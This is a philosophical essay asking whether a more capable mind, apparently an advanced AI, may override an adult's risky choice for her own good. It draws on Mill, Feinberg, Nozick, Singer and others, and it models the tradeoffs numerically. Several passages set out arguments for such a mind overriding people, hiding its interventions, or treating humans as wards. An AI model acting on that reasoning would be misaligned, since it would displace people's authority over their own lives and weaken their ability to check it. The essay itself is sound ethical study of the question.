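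How much this matters to a more capable mind depends on what the mind already knows. If it can foresee how Ana's voyage will turn out, it could publish the result and spare her the trip. Mill says diversity is a good only until mankind become much more capable of recognising all sides of the truth, and a defender of the mind could say that it has now reached that point on mankind's behalf. But Mill also thinks unoriginal people cannot see in advance how originality will be useful to them. A mind that wanted people to discover new ways of living might have to let them try things it would have advised against.

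Two recent economic models make Mill's worry more precise. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model people who receive personalised recommendations from AI. When the advice is accurate enough and people readily cut back their own effort in response, the general knowledge they share can eventually vanish, even though each person still gets good advice. Welfare can therefore fall as AI becomes more accurate. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) stresses that this result depends partly on how readily people cut back, and that popular accounts wrongly turn it into a claim that more accurate AI is always worse. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, find that replacing several specialised systems for pooling knowledge with a single global one makes learning worse in at least one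 respect.

These are models, not observations. The danger in the first model is that people stop producing knowledge that everyone relies on. A mind that could do all the necessary investigating itself would mostly avoid this danger, but one that learned about human lives by watching people live them would lose a source of knowledge each time it stopped someone.

The argument also defends Ana's liberty for the wrong reason, at least from her point of view. If she may sail because others will learn from it, the same reasoning might justify pressuring her to sail when she doesn't want to. Mill would certainly have rejected that, so the argument can only supplement a case for her liberty that rests on something else.

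### Why a firm rule might still do better

Mill calls a person's independence in matters that concern only himself "absolute". A utilitarian can have reason to endorse a rule without exceptions, rather than judge each case by its consequences, because people who try to do what is best in each case don't always produce the best results.

Suppose an official is 80 per cent confident about each override but is right only half the time. With Ana's numbers, the official expects each override to gain people 10 on average, but it actually loses them 5. A rule of never overriding would do better than the official's honest judgement, and the official could not discover this by introspection. Power can make this overconfidence worse. Mill allows the "strong man of genius" only the freedom to point out the way, and says that the power to compel others corrupts him.

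Overrides could also be abused. Suppose a reliable mind would leave each person 15 better off on average, a mind that somebody has captured for their own ends would leave each person 60 worse off, and people can't tell which one they have. Allowing overrides is then worthwhile only if they are more than 80 per cent sure that the mind is reliable.

Even if a mind makes the same error in every life it manages, the expected gain need not change. If the mind had a 0.9 chance of being right about everyone and a 0.1 chance of being wrong about everyone, the expected gain would still be 15 per person, and a strict maximiser would not object to the losses arriving together. But if the mind kept every would-be sailor ashore, no voyage could show that it was wrong. In his defence of free speech, Mill argues that people can trust their opinions only if others are free to contradict them. Letting some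 people sail would leave the mind's opinions open to contradiction in practice. Mill applies his condition to "a being with human faculties", which leaves open whether a different kind of being could be sure of itself without being open to contradiction.

Mill thought a more competent administration might make things worse. He argued that if the government employed all the country's ablest people, everyone else would look to it for direction and, lacking practical experience, lose the ability to criticise or check it. People governed by a more capable mind could lose that ability gradually while the mind was still serving them well, and notice the loss only when something went wrong.

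All these reasons for a firm rule depend on some chance of bias, capture, error or lasting harm to human abilities. If a mind was accurate, knew when it was likely to be wrong, could not be captured, and counted the long-term effects of its own power, it could do at least as well as the rule by following the rule only when that gave the best results.

However, the people deciding whether to allow such a mind this power wouldn't know that it met these conditions, because a captured mind would offer the same assurances. They could therefore have good welfarist reasons to ban overrides even if that mind would never have made a mistake. The mind might also have reason to respect the ban, because a successful override could teach people to tolerate overrides by less reliable minds.

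### Whether all humans could fall under Mill's exception

Mill's principle protects only people "in the maturity of their faculties". He excluded children and societies he called "backward", and he accepted despotism over "barbarians" if it aimed to improve them and actually did so. A more capable mind could apply the same reasoning to all human beings, since they may all still be children compared with it.

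Mill's text gives this little support. He sets the cut-off at the point where people become capable of improvement through "free and equal discussion". Before that, he says, they could only obey an Akbar or a Charlemagne, if they were lucky enough to find one. The cut-off doesn't depend on how clever the ruler is. Ana can follow an argument about storms and change her mind if it is a good one, and she doesn't lose that ability when she meets a mind that argues better than she does. If anything, a mind that could explain things unusually well would have less excuse for using force. Listening to the mind's advice and still deciding to go doesn't show that Ana is immature, either.

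Saunders (2023), in *A Millian Case for Censoring Vaccine Misinformation*, argues that Mill meant to protect people who can reflect well enough, even if far from ideally, which includes most adults most of the time. Saunders thinks people can temporarily fall below that level, such as when someone is too delirious or agitated to take in a warning about an unsafe bridge. Whether the level should rise once more capable minds exist is a separate question.

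When Mill wrote of "equal" discussion, he was concerned with whether people can improve through discussion among themselves. They could still do that if the mind's reasons were too complex for any human to follow, though a defender of the mind might argue that its discussions with Ana would then be unequal, since she might have to take its conclusions on trust. Mill also set strict conditions for treating adults as children. He wrote that limiting the number of beer-houses to keep workers from temptation would be legitimate only after every effort to educate them for freedom had failed and it had been "definitively proved" that they could be governed only as children. And because he allowed despotism only as a means of improvement, a guardian would have to work to make itself unnecessary. If people had to be as capable as the guardian to count as mature, hardly anyone would ever qualify,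 and the guardianship would be permanent.

Mill, who worked for the East India Company for thirty-five years, used this exception to defend British rule in India, arguing that its people were not yet ready to govern themselves. The British judged who was ready, and they had a great deal to gain from judging that Indians were not. *On Liberty* itself contains an objection to this. Mill writes that wherever one class is dominant, much of a country's morality comes from that class's interests and its feelings of superiority. His examples include planters and the black people they enslaved. A mind that gave everyone's interests equal weight would not have the colonisers' motive, but the people it classified as immature would have to trust its claim to be impartial.

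### The slavery contract

Mill allows one exception for competent adults. He thinks the law should treat an agreement to become a slave as void, even if the person made it freely. Philosophers use this case to test whether his defence of liberty is really utilitarian.

Mill reasons that we normally leave people's voluntary choices alone because choosing something is evidence that it is good for them, or at least bearable. A person who sells himself into slavery gives up all his later choices at once, so his staying a slave is no evidence that slavery suits him. Mill concludes that "to be allowed to alienate his freedom" is not freedom.

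Dworkin thinks part of this argument fails. The slave's later conduct may be no evidence of what is good for him, but his original choice was free, and he may have judged his interests correctly. Dworkin therefore thinks the main reason for refusing to recognise the contract must be to protect the person's freedom to make future choices. He takes this as evidence of a second line of thought in Mill, alongside the utilitarian one. On the utilitarian view, paternalism is wrong because it does more harm than good, which can only support a presumption against it, since the facts might turn out otherwise. Mill is usually careful to allow exceptions to such rules, even the rule against lying. Dworkin thinks Mill's ban on paternalism is absolute because Mill also believes that coercing someone for their own good denies their status as an independent person.

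Fuchs (2001), in *Autonomy, Slavery, and Mill's Critique of Paternalism*, disagrees and argues that Mill is a consistent utilitarian. On this reading, Mill uses the idea of autonomy in at least three senses and ties it closely to utility, and this connection explains both the general ban and the departures from it, including the slavery contract. Arneson (1980), in *Mill versus Paternalism*, defends the ban itself, arguing that Mill's principle, on its best interpretation, can meet its critics' objections and is more attractive than the weaker principles Dworkin and the philosopher Joel Feinberg offered in its place. A defender of an absolute ban could also point out that refusing to enforce a slavery contract doesn't force anyone to stop serving a master. But Mill describes the refusal as limiting the person's power to dispose of his own life, so he seems to have regarded it as a real exception.

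The answer affects what a welfarist mind could learn from Mill. If Fuchs is right, the mind should count Ana's autonomy as part of her utility, and it might still conclude that it should stop her. If Dworkin is right, some of what persuades people in *On Liberty* is not a claim about consequences, and a mind that calculated consequences perfectly could still miss it.

Dworkin would instead allow paternalism only when it preserves a wider range of freedom for the person concerned. A more capable mind could try to use this principle to justify stopping Ana, since she will make no more choices if she drowns. The same reasoning would also justify banning mountaineering, and Dworkin resists it, saying that people are entitled to take some risks with their lives, even very great ones. It is hard to base that entitlement on how many choices a person will have left, because Ana would probably have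 more if she stayed at home.

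## Autonomy as one interest among others

If the mind disables Ana's boat, she may make more choices over her lifetime, but she will have lost this one. A welfarist can count that as a loss to her. If it is good for Ana to direct her life by her own judgement, then doing so is one of her interests, and a mind that claims to weigh her interests fairly has to weigh it along with her health and safety. Someone who defends Ana in this way can accept the maximising premise and object only that the mind left this interest out of its calculation.

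### Why directing one's own life might be good for a person

People can value autonomy as a means to other goods, as something they want, or as a good in its own right. If a mind with better judgement overrode someone's choice, it could make up for the loss of autonomy in some of these respects more easily than in others.

Schmidt (2015), in *Why Animals have an Interest in Freedom*, adds to Mill's reasons for thinking freedom useful. Suppose two people both want to teach, and do. One could also have become a lawyer, a politician or an accountant, while the other could only teach or do nothing. The person with more options is better placed, because people's wants change and they often don't know what would suit them. Schmidt cites psychologists who found an "end of history illusion", in which people admit they have changed a great deal but expect to stay as they are. A more capable mind could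 predict such changes and give Ana new options as she came to want them, so this reason for keeping her options open weakens as the mind's predictions improve.

Schmidt's other reason is that it is bad for people to feel helpless. In a 1967 experiment by Martin Seligman and Steve Maier, two groups of dogs received the same electric shocks, but only one group had a panel it could press to stop the shocks for both. The dogs that had control recovered quickly, while the others later showed signs of helplessness, which can carry over to different situations. So lack of control can harm an animal even when everything else that happens to it is the same. But the experimenters were hurting these dogs, so the result is weak evidence about someone whose guardian arranges only good things. Schmidt also notes that it matters whether people *perceive* themselves as in control, so a mind might avoid some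 of the harm by hiding what it did.

In *Do animals have an interest in liberty?*, Cochrane (2009) uses the example of the film *The Truman Show*. Truman Burbank has a very pleasant life, with good friends and a loving wife, but he doesn't know that he is the star of a television programme and that his friends and wife are actors. Most viewers think it would be better for him to learn the truth, even if he enjoyed his life less afterwards. If they are right, enjoyment isn't the only reason liberty is good for people.

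Cochrane also denies that liberty is good only because it helps people get what they want. He imagines a slave whose upbringing has taught her that her life is worth less than her master's, and who wants above all to serve him. She gets what she wants, yet most people think she would be better off free. Cochrane argues that adjusting the theories to fit these cases, by counting only the pleasures of people who govern themselves or only desires that people have formed freely, treats liberty as valuable in itself. He traces liberty's value to most adults' capacity to frame, revise and pursue their own idea of a good life, which he calls autonomy.

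Both cases contain other wrongs, however. Everyone Truman loves is deceiving him, and the slave has learned to despise herself. Someone could object to the deceit and the self-contempt without thinking that control over one's life is valuable in itself. Wilcox (2021), in *The Intrinsic Value of Liberty for Non-Human Animals*, describes a case without either. Florence is a horse on a nature reserve, where a devoted ranger plans every minute of her day so that every desire that matters to her well-being is met. She is thriving, but she never chooses anything. Wilcox thinks she is missing something good for her, and puts opportunities for self-determination on an objective list of goods, alongside happiness or satisfied desires. The case may not persuade someone who does not already share that judgement, whether it involves a horse or a person.

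If autonomy matters only because people want it, someone who doesn't mind being overridden loses nothing by it, while Ana, who minds very much, loses a good deal. If autonomy is good in itself, even Cochrane's contented slave loses something.

### Singer's treatment of autonomy

Singer, whose principle the mind accepts, does not treat autonomy as good in itself. In *Practical Ethics* he defines it as the capacity to choose and to act on one's own decisions, and says utilitarians do not respect it for its own sake. They can still give it weight indirectly. A preference utilitarian, who wants to satisfy people's preferences as far as possible, thinks it wrong to act against a preference unless contrary preferences outweigh it. A hedonistic utilitarian can treat people's preferences as evidence of what makes them happy.

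Nobody else has a stake in Ana's case, so only her own preferences, such as a wish to reach old age, could outweigh her wish to sail. That wish would be hard to outweigh. Singer thinks killing a person is especially bad partly because it often makes nonsense of what they have been trying to do for months or years. Stopping Ana after years of preparation would do this on a smaller scale.

*Practical Ethics* also borrows the philosopher R. M. Hare's distinction between two levels of moral thinking. At the critical level, people work out what would have the best consequences, even in far-fetched cases. At the intuitive level, they follow broad principles that usually turn out well. Singer calls respect for autonomy a prime example of such a principle. Hare thinks people should rely on principles mostly because of human weaknesses, since they may be in a hurry, angry, biased towards themselves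 or bad at predicting consequences. A more capable mind would have fewer of these weaknesses, so its main reason to follow the principle might be the risk of abuse.

Singer doesn't think even ordinary people should always follow the principle. He suggests that Mill may have overestimated most people's rationality, and that it may occasionally be right to stop choices that are "obviously not rationally based" and that people will certainly regret. The choice made by Conly's man with the antifreeze would probably qualify. Ana's voyage is dangerous but not obviously irrational, and many sailors are glad they went even when things go badly, so it probably wouldn't qualify.

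Singer is much more cautious about killing people for their own good when they have not agreed to it. In his view, anyone who did this would have to be a better judge than the person of whether that person's life was worth living, and there could hardly be better evidence that it is than the person's wish to go on living. The only plausible exception he sees is someone who does not realise what agony lies ahead, such as a person who has fallen into the hands of sadistic killers. He says that such cases are more common in fiction than in reality, and that people should treat the rule against killing without consent as absolute for all practical purposes.

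But Singer is writing for people who can seldom foresee what the victim cannot. His exception would apply more often to a mind that foresaw much more, at least in less extreme cases, where a person is choosing something with terrible results that only the mind can predict. Such a mind might have better evidence of what is good for Ana than her wish to sail. Her wish would still count as a preference, but it would count for less than if it were also the best evidence available.

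The chapter on equality in *Practical Ethics* is more helpful to Ana. Singer repeats his list of people's most important interests a few pages later, this time without limiting freedom to pursue one's projects to freedom from "unnecessary" interference. Both times he says that intelligence makes no difference to such interests. A mind that accepted his principle therefore couldn't give less weight to Ana's interest in running her own life on the grounds that she was less intelligent. Singer doesn't say how much this interest should weigh against other things that are good for her.

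### How the loss changes the calculation

The cost C that Mill's arguments added to the calculation covered everything a person loses by being overridden, including practice at making choices. Let A stand for the part that Ana loses simply because someone else makes the decision. Leaving the other losses aside, A takes the place of C, and overriding her does her good on average only if:

p > (L + A) / (G + L)

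With G still at 20 and L at 30, an A of 8 raises the required probability from 0.6 to 0.76, and an A of 15 raises it to 0.9. If A is 20, no level of accuracy is enough.

So this view limits paternalism without ruling it out. The mind may take the antifreeze from Conly's man, since he gains his life and loses only a decision to drink something he didn't want. It may not choose Ana's friends for her if the only gain is slightly better company. In cases between these, the answer depends on the size of A, which would presumably be smaller if the mind made Ana wait a month for better weather than if it kept her ashore for good.

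A may also tend to grow with G, because the choices people get most badly wrong, such as whom to marry, are often the ones they care most about making for themselves. But G can still be larger than A, as it is with seatbelts. If A were always at least as large as G, a mind could never do people good by overriding them, however well it judged.

If autonomy is part of well-being, the mind should be a better judge of A too, since it is by definition a better judge of what is good for people. Ana might insist that making this decision matters more to her than anything else, while the mind correctly predicts that she will hardly think about it in a year. On a desire theory, how strongly she feels about it now might settle the matter or might be only one consideration among many. On an objective list theory, she could simply be mistaken. Cochrane says that autonomous people may decide for themselves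 whether to accept interference or hand decisions over to someone else. That fits his view that liberty is good *for* them, but it doesn't explain how the mind should weigh Ana's loss when she has refused.

A could even be negative. If self-direction is good for Ana, so are the years of it she would lose by drowning. Suppose making this decision herself is worth 8 to her, her remaining years of self-direction are worth 100, and staying ashore improves her chance of living through them by 10 percentage points. Stopping her would then deprive her of 8 in autonomy but preserve an expected 10, making A −2. The mind's probability of being right would need to be only just over 0.56, less than if autonomy had counted for nothing. Anyone who finds it perverse to stop Ana for the sake of her autonomy has a reason to doubt that autonomy is only a good to be weighed.

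### Many small overrides

So far the calculation has covered only one choice. Suppose the mind overrides Ana a hundred times in small matters. It cancels a purchase she would regret, changes what she eats, holds back an angry message, and turns off the film that is keeping her up. With each override she gains 1 and loses 0.5 in autonomy, so all hundred leave her 50 better off. But by the end she may no longer be directing her own life. If this is a further loss of 70, the total is −20, and she would have been better off if the mind had never intervened.

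A mind that judged each override separately would miss the further loss. If it considers one override on its own, Ana would still be running the rest of her life, so it correctly finds a gain of 0.5. If the other ninety-nine are already in place, Ana has already lost control, and giving back one decision would not restore it, so the mind again finds a gain of 0.5. It could judge all hundred overrides correctly in this way and still leave her 20 worse off.

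People use many small choices to build something larger, so counting the further loss is not double counting. Wilcox points out that if Florence lived in the wild, she would want more than exercise and company. She would come to want to swim in a particular lake, run through a particular meadow and spend time with one horse rather than another. The ranger can't satisfy these desires because his schedule keeps her from forming them. In the same way, a person might get everything she wanted each day and never form a plan for her life.

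Schmidt draws a similar contrast between single choices and lasting arrangements. If you are sure which option you want in the next ten seconds, you don't seem to lose anything if it is the only one available. But rules and institutions usually fix many people's options for years, so Schmidt thinks they should leave people more choice, even if no single choice seems to need it.

A maximiser can accept all this and judge the policy as a whole. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the further loss grows with the square of the number of overrides and reaches 70 at a hundred. After *n* overrides, Ana's net gain would be:

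0.5*n* − 0.007*n*²

The first override adds only 0.007 to the further loss, too little for anyone to notice. Ana's net gain peaks at about 9, after about 36 overrides, and from the seventy-second onwards she is worse off than if the mind had left her alone. A mind that knew this would limit its overrides to the choices where it could do the most good. It might choose to stop the voyage first, since that would bring a gain of 20. The accumulation argument is therefore a much stronger objection to constant management of Ana's life than to one serious intervention.

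Rationing overrides would be harder if they came from many sources. If a hundred AI systems each overrode Ana once, they could do the same damage as one system that overrode her a hundred times. Each system's operators could correctly report that it had done her good, and they could discover the combined harm only by comparing records.

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, expects people to lose their autonomy gradually even if AI acts in humanity's best interests. In this account, a very capable AI would in effect put the human race under a conservatorship, a legal arrangement in which a guardian decides for someone who can't look after their own interests. People would let AI decide what they eat, whom they date and which job they take, because they would get worse results by deciding for themselves, and they would lose the skills they stopped using. Most would hand over these decisions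 willingly, so Krook is not mainly describing paternalism. But the harm builds up as it does under paternalism, through steps that each look sensible on their own.

Krook also claims that no reward could adequately compensate for the loss of autonomy, which would replace the 70 in Ana's case with an unlimited loss. Krook's example is the "happy slave" described by pro-slavery writers in the American South. In response, Krook cites Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and wrote that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. This is good evidence that slaveholders were wrong about how slaves felt, but it does not show that autonomy outweighs any amount of happiness, because the slaves Douglass described had neither. Krook's claim is also about losing control of one's life as a whole, so someone could accept it and still think that losing a single decision does very little harm.

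### Whether a more capable mind could deny the interest altogether

A mind that wanted to manage people's lives might argue that self-direction has no value to them in itself, as people already argue about animals. Cochrane argues that sentient animals have desires and act on them, but that there is little evidence that most can reflect on those desires or choose what to live for. For most animals, then, liberty is good only as a means, for instance because an animal suffers in a cramped cage. He thinks breeding and training a child from birth to be a gymnast would plainly wrong the child even if nobody was cruel, while doing the same with a show-jumping horse need not harm it. A well-treated pet dog can pursue food, comfort and company although its owner controls its life, but a kindly treated slave can't choose and lead a life of her own.

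Cochrane also rejects the argument that freedom is good for animals because it lets them live as their species naturally does. A stag that fights over territory may be a better example of a stag, but the fight isn't good for him if he loses and is badly injured. Likewise, even if it is natural for people to run their own lives, that alone does not show that this liberty is good for them.

Someone can think that animals have no such interest and still treat them as equals. *In defence of sentient rights* (Cochrane, 2026) argues that all sentient beings have equal moral value and basic rights, based on interests such as life, freedom from suffering and equal consideration. Cochrane's earlier paper held that people may keep and use most animals as long as the animals are not harmed. A mind that took the same view of humans could count their pain as much as its own and still keep them in comfortable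 captivity.

To reach that view, the mind might argue that people don't really frame their own ends. Ana chose sailing from the few ways of life she had heard of, for reasons she could only partly explain. The mind might be able to compare thousands of possible lives and revise each of its aims in light of all the others. By that standard, Ana could seem as locked into her ends as Cochrane thinks most animals are.

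But his argument depends on whether a being has the capacity, not on how it compares with other beings. A horse would lack the capacity even if there were no humans to compare it with. Ana has it, because she can ask whether the voyage is worth what she would give up for it and change her mind if she decides it isn't. She can still do this even if another mind does it much better. And when Cochrane uses Truman and the slave to show that liberty is good in itself, he does not assume that either was an especially good reasoner.

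The interest in self-direction may come in degrees. Singer told the National Humanities Center (2011) that he had come to think beings differ by degree, with no sharp cut-off, in how well they can anticipate the future, and that judgements about how wrong it is to kill them should reflect this. If self-direction works in the same way, the mind may have a stronger interest in running its own life than Ana has in running hers. That could matter if the two interests conflicted. But when the mind considers overriding Ana for her own good, it has to compare A with G, both parts of her well-being. If deciding for herself was worth 8 to her before the mind existed, it is still worth 8.

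The mind could still argue that autonomy as humans have it adds little to any human life, regardless of who else exists. That claim about human well-being would need a better answer to cases like Truman's. If the mind was merely unsure, Cochrane's treatment of great apes, whales and dolphins suggests it should leave humans free. He doesn't know whether these animals can reflect on their ends. Anecdotes describe gorillas expressing regret, but some experiments suggest that even great apes cannot hold back their immediate desires. Because confining these animals might be harmful in itself, he thinks states should ban keeping and using them.

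Several of Cochrane's critics think an interest in liberty requires much less than he supposes. *Animals Do Have an Interest in Liberty* suggests that the capacity for agency is enough. Wilcox agrees and adds that valuing liberty only as a means would permit far too much control. Suppose a dog enjoys eating grass that sometimes upsets his stomach, and the pleasure and discomfort exactly balance over his life. If liberty matters only as a means, his owner could stop him every day without any further reason. Martindale, drawing on studies of animal behaviour, argues that acting on their own will is important to animals' well-being, and that their interest in liberty is fundamental whether or not liberty is good in itself. *Liberty and valuing sentient life* starts from the public's ordinary concern about animal suffering and argues that even this leaves room for an interest in liberty for its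 own sake.

If these critics are right, the more capable mind can't deny that humans have an interest in autonomy by setting a higher standard for reflection, because humans clearly act on their own will. Cochrane's view also gives humans this interest, since most adults can frame and revise their ends. Both sides therefore agree that Ana has it, though they disagree about horses and dogs.

Schmidt takes no position on whether liberty is good for animals in itself, but gives a reason to think that a large gap in understanding could make interference worse. People put up with an uncomfortable medical procedure or a cramped journey because they know what it is for. An animal doesn't know the purpose, so it may find the same restriction much more frightening. If a mind's reasons were too complex for any human to follow, the people it overrode might feel much as a captured animal does. A very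 capable mind could probably explain enough to prevent most of this distress, but where it couldn't, Ana's limited understanding would make being overridden worse for her.

None of these arguments establishes how large the loss is. Wilcox thinks it can sometimes be right to restrict an animal's liberty, and Schmidt would often restrict it to relieve suffering. A mind could agree with both that self-direction is good for Ana and still calculate that keeping her ashore is better.

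## Autonomy as a limit on what may be done to a person

A mind that counts autonomy as one of Ana's interests will still keep her ashore if her other interests outweigh it. Giving autonomy more weight only raises the gain needed to justify stopping her. Many people who think the voyage is Ana's decision mean that the mind may not stop her even if doing so would serve her interests better overall. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick called such a limit a side constraint.

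### How a constraint differs from a heavy weight

Someone who cares about rights can try to minimise violations, whoever commits them, which Nozick calls a "utilitarianism of rights". Alternatively, they can treat rights as "side constraints", or limits on their own actions, and pursue their goals only in ways that violate nobody's rights. Suppose a mob enraged by a crime is killing people and burning houses, and an official could calm it by punishing someone he knows to be innocent. He should do so if his goal is to minimise violations, because the mob would otherwise commit worse ones, but he may not if rights are side constraints.

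The same choice can arise within one person's life. Suppose Ana knowingly decides to move in with a domineering brother who will later force five important decisions on her, and the mind can prevent this only by blocking the move. If making each decision herself is worth 8 to her, blocking the move makes her lose 8 and keep 40, so the weighing favors blocking it. Giving each decision more weight would not change that, since at 1,000 each she would lose 1,000 and keep 5,000. A side constraint forbids the mind to block the move, because it limits what the mind itself does to Ana, and the later interference would come from her brother.

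If autonomy is a constraint, the mind also can't justify stopping Ana's voyage by saying that she would live longer and make more decisions of her own. Without the constraint, stopping her could, oddly, count as a gain for her autonomy.

Nozick considers the objection that, if violations are so bad, it seems irrational to refuse to commit one when doing so would prevent five. He answers that constraints express Kant's idea that people are ends and not merely means. Suppose a neighbour lends you a tool on condition that you don't use it in a certain way unless you stand to gain a great deal. It is still a tool in that respect, and would stop being one only if no gain, however large, could lift the condition.

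This answer works better against sacrificing people than against paternalism, because a mind that stops Ana for her own good is not using her to benefit someone else. Nozick says that ruling out paternalism as well requires stressing that each person has their own life to lead. He does not develop that argument, but adopts the position that people may do anything to themselves, or let others do it to them, unless they have an obligation to someone else not to. He invites readers who disagree to set the issue aside.

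### Whether constraints would bind beings above us

Nozick also asks whether constraints would protect people from superior beings. He begins with a view he calls "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". On this view, an animal's happiness counts as much as a person's. People may harm animals whenever the benefits outweigh the harm, but nobody may sacrifice a person on those grounds. Nozick suggests that beings from another galaxy might be superior to us in the way we think we are superior to animals.

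He imagines a scale with three ranks. Nobody may sacrifice beings of the highest rank for anyone else's sake. Beings of the middle rank may be sacrificed only for those above them, and beings of the lowest rank for their equals as well. People usually assume they are at the top, but they might be in the middle. They would not notice the difference unless they met a higher being, because both views have the same implications for every case people have actually faced. So even complete confidence that humans may not sacrifice one another is poor evidence about what a higher being may do to them.

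In Nozick's example, visitors from another planet pass in childhood through every stage of moral development that human psychologists have identified, and then through fourteen more. They can't explain the later stages to us. They say their moral maturity lets them see that it is permissible to sacrifice us for the sake of their higher capacities. Nozick leaves open whether they are right, but points out that a later stage need not be a better one, since people also have to pass through earlier stages to reach senility. He still grants that we might be wrong, and that it is hard to think about such moral authorities without becoming less sure of our own view.

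The visitors want to use us for their own benefit. A mind that accepted equal consideration would not do that merely because it was superior, but it could still adopt a version of the split view. It might give human interests the same weight as its own but observe constraints only towards minds as capable as itself. It would then be free to manage Ana's life for her own good, but not a peer's. Anyone who wants a constraint to protect Ana has to say what about her qualifies her for that protection.

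Nozick bases the limits on how others may treat a person on the person's ability to guide their life by an overall conception of what it should be. He conjectures that this ability matters because only a being that can shape its life in this way can give it meaning. He also considers high intelligence, but it seems a strange reason for the limits, and if it were the reason, still more intelligent beings might be exempt from them in how they treat us. The capacity to choose is not obviously enough either. If a being could make only one autonomous choice in its life, between flavours of ice cream, and would forget it immediately, it is unclear that others would have strong reasons to let it choose.

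Ana has this ability even if the mind is much better at planning. But Nozick admits that his conjecture leaves a question open. If meaning is so valuable, a utilitarian could try to maximise it in people's lives, and the mind would again be weighing gains against losses.

### Feinberg's personal sovereignty

Feinberg (1983), in *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy*, describes a limit on paternalism. He compares a person's authority over their own life to a nation's authority over its territory, and contrasts this with the local autonomy that Britain might grant to Scotland or Wales. A state that grants local autonomy can take it back, whereas nobody grants a sovereign nation its authority. If the mind let Ana run her life only when it expected her to do it well, she would have local autonomy at most. On Feinberg's view she is sovereign, and she must be the one to decide what to do with her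 life, "for better or worse", because the life she risks is her own.

A person's domain includes their body, privacy and property, and at least the most important decisions about how to live, such as whom to marry and which career to enter. Feinberg starts from Mill's idea of self-regarding choices to draw the domain's boundaries. He describes a bachelor who drinks himself into a stupor every evening and gets up fresh for work. The man could be doing something more useful, he saddens his friends, and he may set a bad example. Feinberg thinks none of this takes his drinking outside his domain, just as it would be preposterous for one country to invade another for failing to stimulate the world economy.

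Sovereignty is all or nothing. A single foreign fishing boat in a nation's territorial waters violates its sovereignty, as do jet fighters over its capital, though the boat is much less serious. Feinberg therefore thinks that liberals who want seat-belt laws should not defend them as small invasions of autonomy that the benefits outweigh. They should instead draw the boundary of autonomy more narrowly, so that it gives absolute protection only to critical life decisions. Ana might then lose her authority over her seat belt, but probably not over a voyage she has spent years preparing for.

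Feinberg thinks one difference between persons and nations strengthens the case for personal sovereignty. Other states may intervene to stop a government from massacring its citizens, because the citizens have rights of their own. Ana's desires and organs have no rights, so nobody can claim to be defending them against her. As Arneson explains, Feinberg also gives the present self authority over the future one, so Ana's choice to make the voyage would stand even if she were certain to regret it at seventy.

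In his later book *Harm to Self*, Feinberg protects a choice only if it is voluntary enough, and he requires more voluntariness when the possible harm is greater or harder to reverse. Ana knows the risks and has thought about them for years, so she would probably pass even a demanding test. If she does, the size of the gap between 60 and 80 makes no difference. Feinberg hopes readers will recognise this idea in their own moral attitudes, especially towards themselves, but he does not claim that he can prove it.

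### Arneson's objections

Arneson thinks Feinberg's arguments against hard paternalism are the best available, but that they fail. His central objection is that every right protects some interest, and violations of the same right can damage that interest a great deal or hardly at all. Stealing a spare shirt button violates the right against theft. Shooting a man who is falling from a tall building violates his right not to be killed, even if he would have hit the ground a second or two later. Likewise, a right against paternalism is violated both by a seat-belt law and by a theocracy that dictates nearly all of a person's important decisions.

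A paternalist can also do enormous good for the person who holds the right. Suppose Ana knows that a freak wave will almost certainly kill her if she leaves now, and on a whim she refuses to wait ten minutes. An absolute constraint would forbid the mind from holding her mooring line until the wave had passed. Arneson thinks one should act against the right when so slight an intrusion would do so much good, and he calls refusing to do so "fanaticism".

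Arneson also argues that Feinberg relies too heavily on the idea of voluntary choice. Nations have a right to base their policies on dreams and delusions, and nobody thinks the United States may send troops into Mexico because Mexican policies rest on false beliefs. If people were sovereign in the same sense, their ignorant and impulsive choices would be protected too. Feinberg doesn't go that far, but he can't justify the limit by pointing to the bad results of such choices, since he protects equally disastrous choices if they are voluntary enough. His view therefore depends on how voluntary a choice is. Arneson doubts that this matters so much, because luck can give people very good lives even if they never choose carefully, or ruin their lives even if they always do.

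Feinberg often defends apparently paternalistic laws by finding some other reason for them. A law requiring hikers to wear red in the hunting season might protect people who had forgotten the danger, taxpayers who would pay for treating injured hikers, and hunters who would feel terrible about shooting someone. Arneson removes these reasons by imagining that every hiker knows the risk and has insurance, and that the hunters would feel no guilt. He still finds the law obviously sensible because it benefits the hikers. His judgment rests on an intuition that a reader who imagines the hikers as people like Ana may not share.

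Arneson's most troubling case is a young man called Tom, who wants to end his life over a passing disappointment, which in one version is that somebody else has adopted the rabbit he wanted. Tom is competent and knows he would get over it. Feinberg's principles imply that nobody may forcibly stop him, and Arneson thinks a theory that implies this is badly flawed. In his view, people have a duty not to waste their lives, although the duty weakens when they can expect little more good from life, as when someone is dying in great pain. Ana is hardly wasting her life by sailing, so Tom's case is a much stronger argument against an absolute right than for stopping her.

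Limiting paternalism may also be unfair to people who choose badly. They could gain a lot from paternalism and tend to be worse off already, whereas good choosers gain little from it. Arneson therefore suspects that opposition to paternalism is an ideology of the good choosers. This objection would be stronger against a constraint on a more capable mind, because almost everyone chooses badly compared with such a mind, and it could leave alone the few people who did not need its help. But the objection relies partly on giving priority to the worse off, which equal consideration does not require. Overriding only the people who needed help would also take the most control away from those who judged least well.

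Arneson claims that paternalism can sometimes be right, and even required, which is enough to defeat an absolute ban. He does not conclude that it is generally a good policy.

### A constraint with a threshold

A defender of constraints can give up the absolute ban and keep most of its protection. On this view, the mind may override Ana only if the gain to her is very large. Nozick himself leaves open whether constraints give way when the alternative is a catastrophe. If T is the threshold, and A is still what Ana loses simply because someone else decides, the mind may override her only if:

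pG − (1 − p)L − A > T

With G at 20, L at 30 and A at 8, a T of 10 raises the required probability from 0.76 to 0.96, and if T is 12 or more, even certainty is not enough. In the freak wave case, by contrast, the mind could hold the mooring line even with T at 50 if doing so were certain to gain Ana 70 and lose her 1 in autonomy.

Raising the threshold T is different from raising A, even though adding 10 to either has exactly the same effect here. A is a claim about how much Ana loses, which the mind can judge better than she can. T is not an estimate of anything good or bad for Ana, so the mind's knowledge of her welfare gives it no special authority to lower T. In the case of the domineering brother, increasing A also made the argument for interference stronger, whereas increasing T makes it harder for that argument to succeed.

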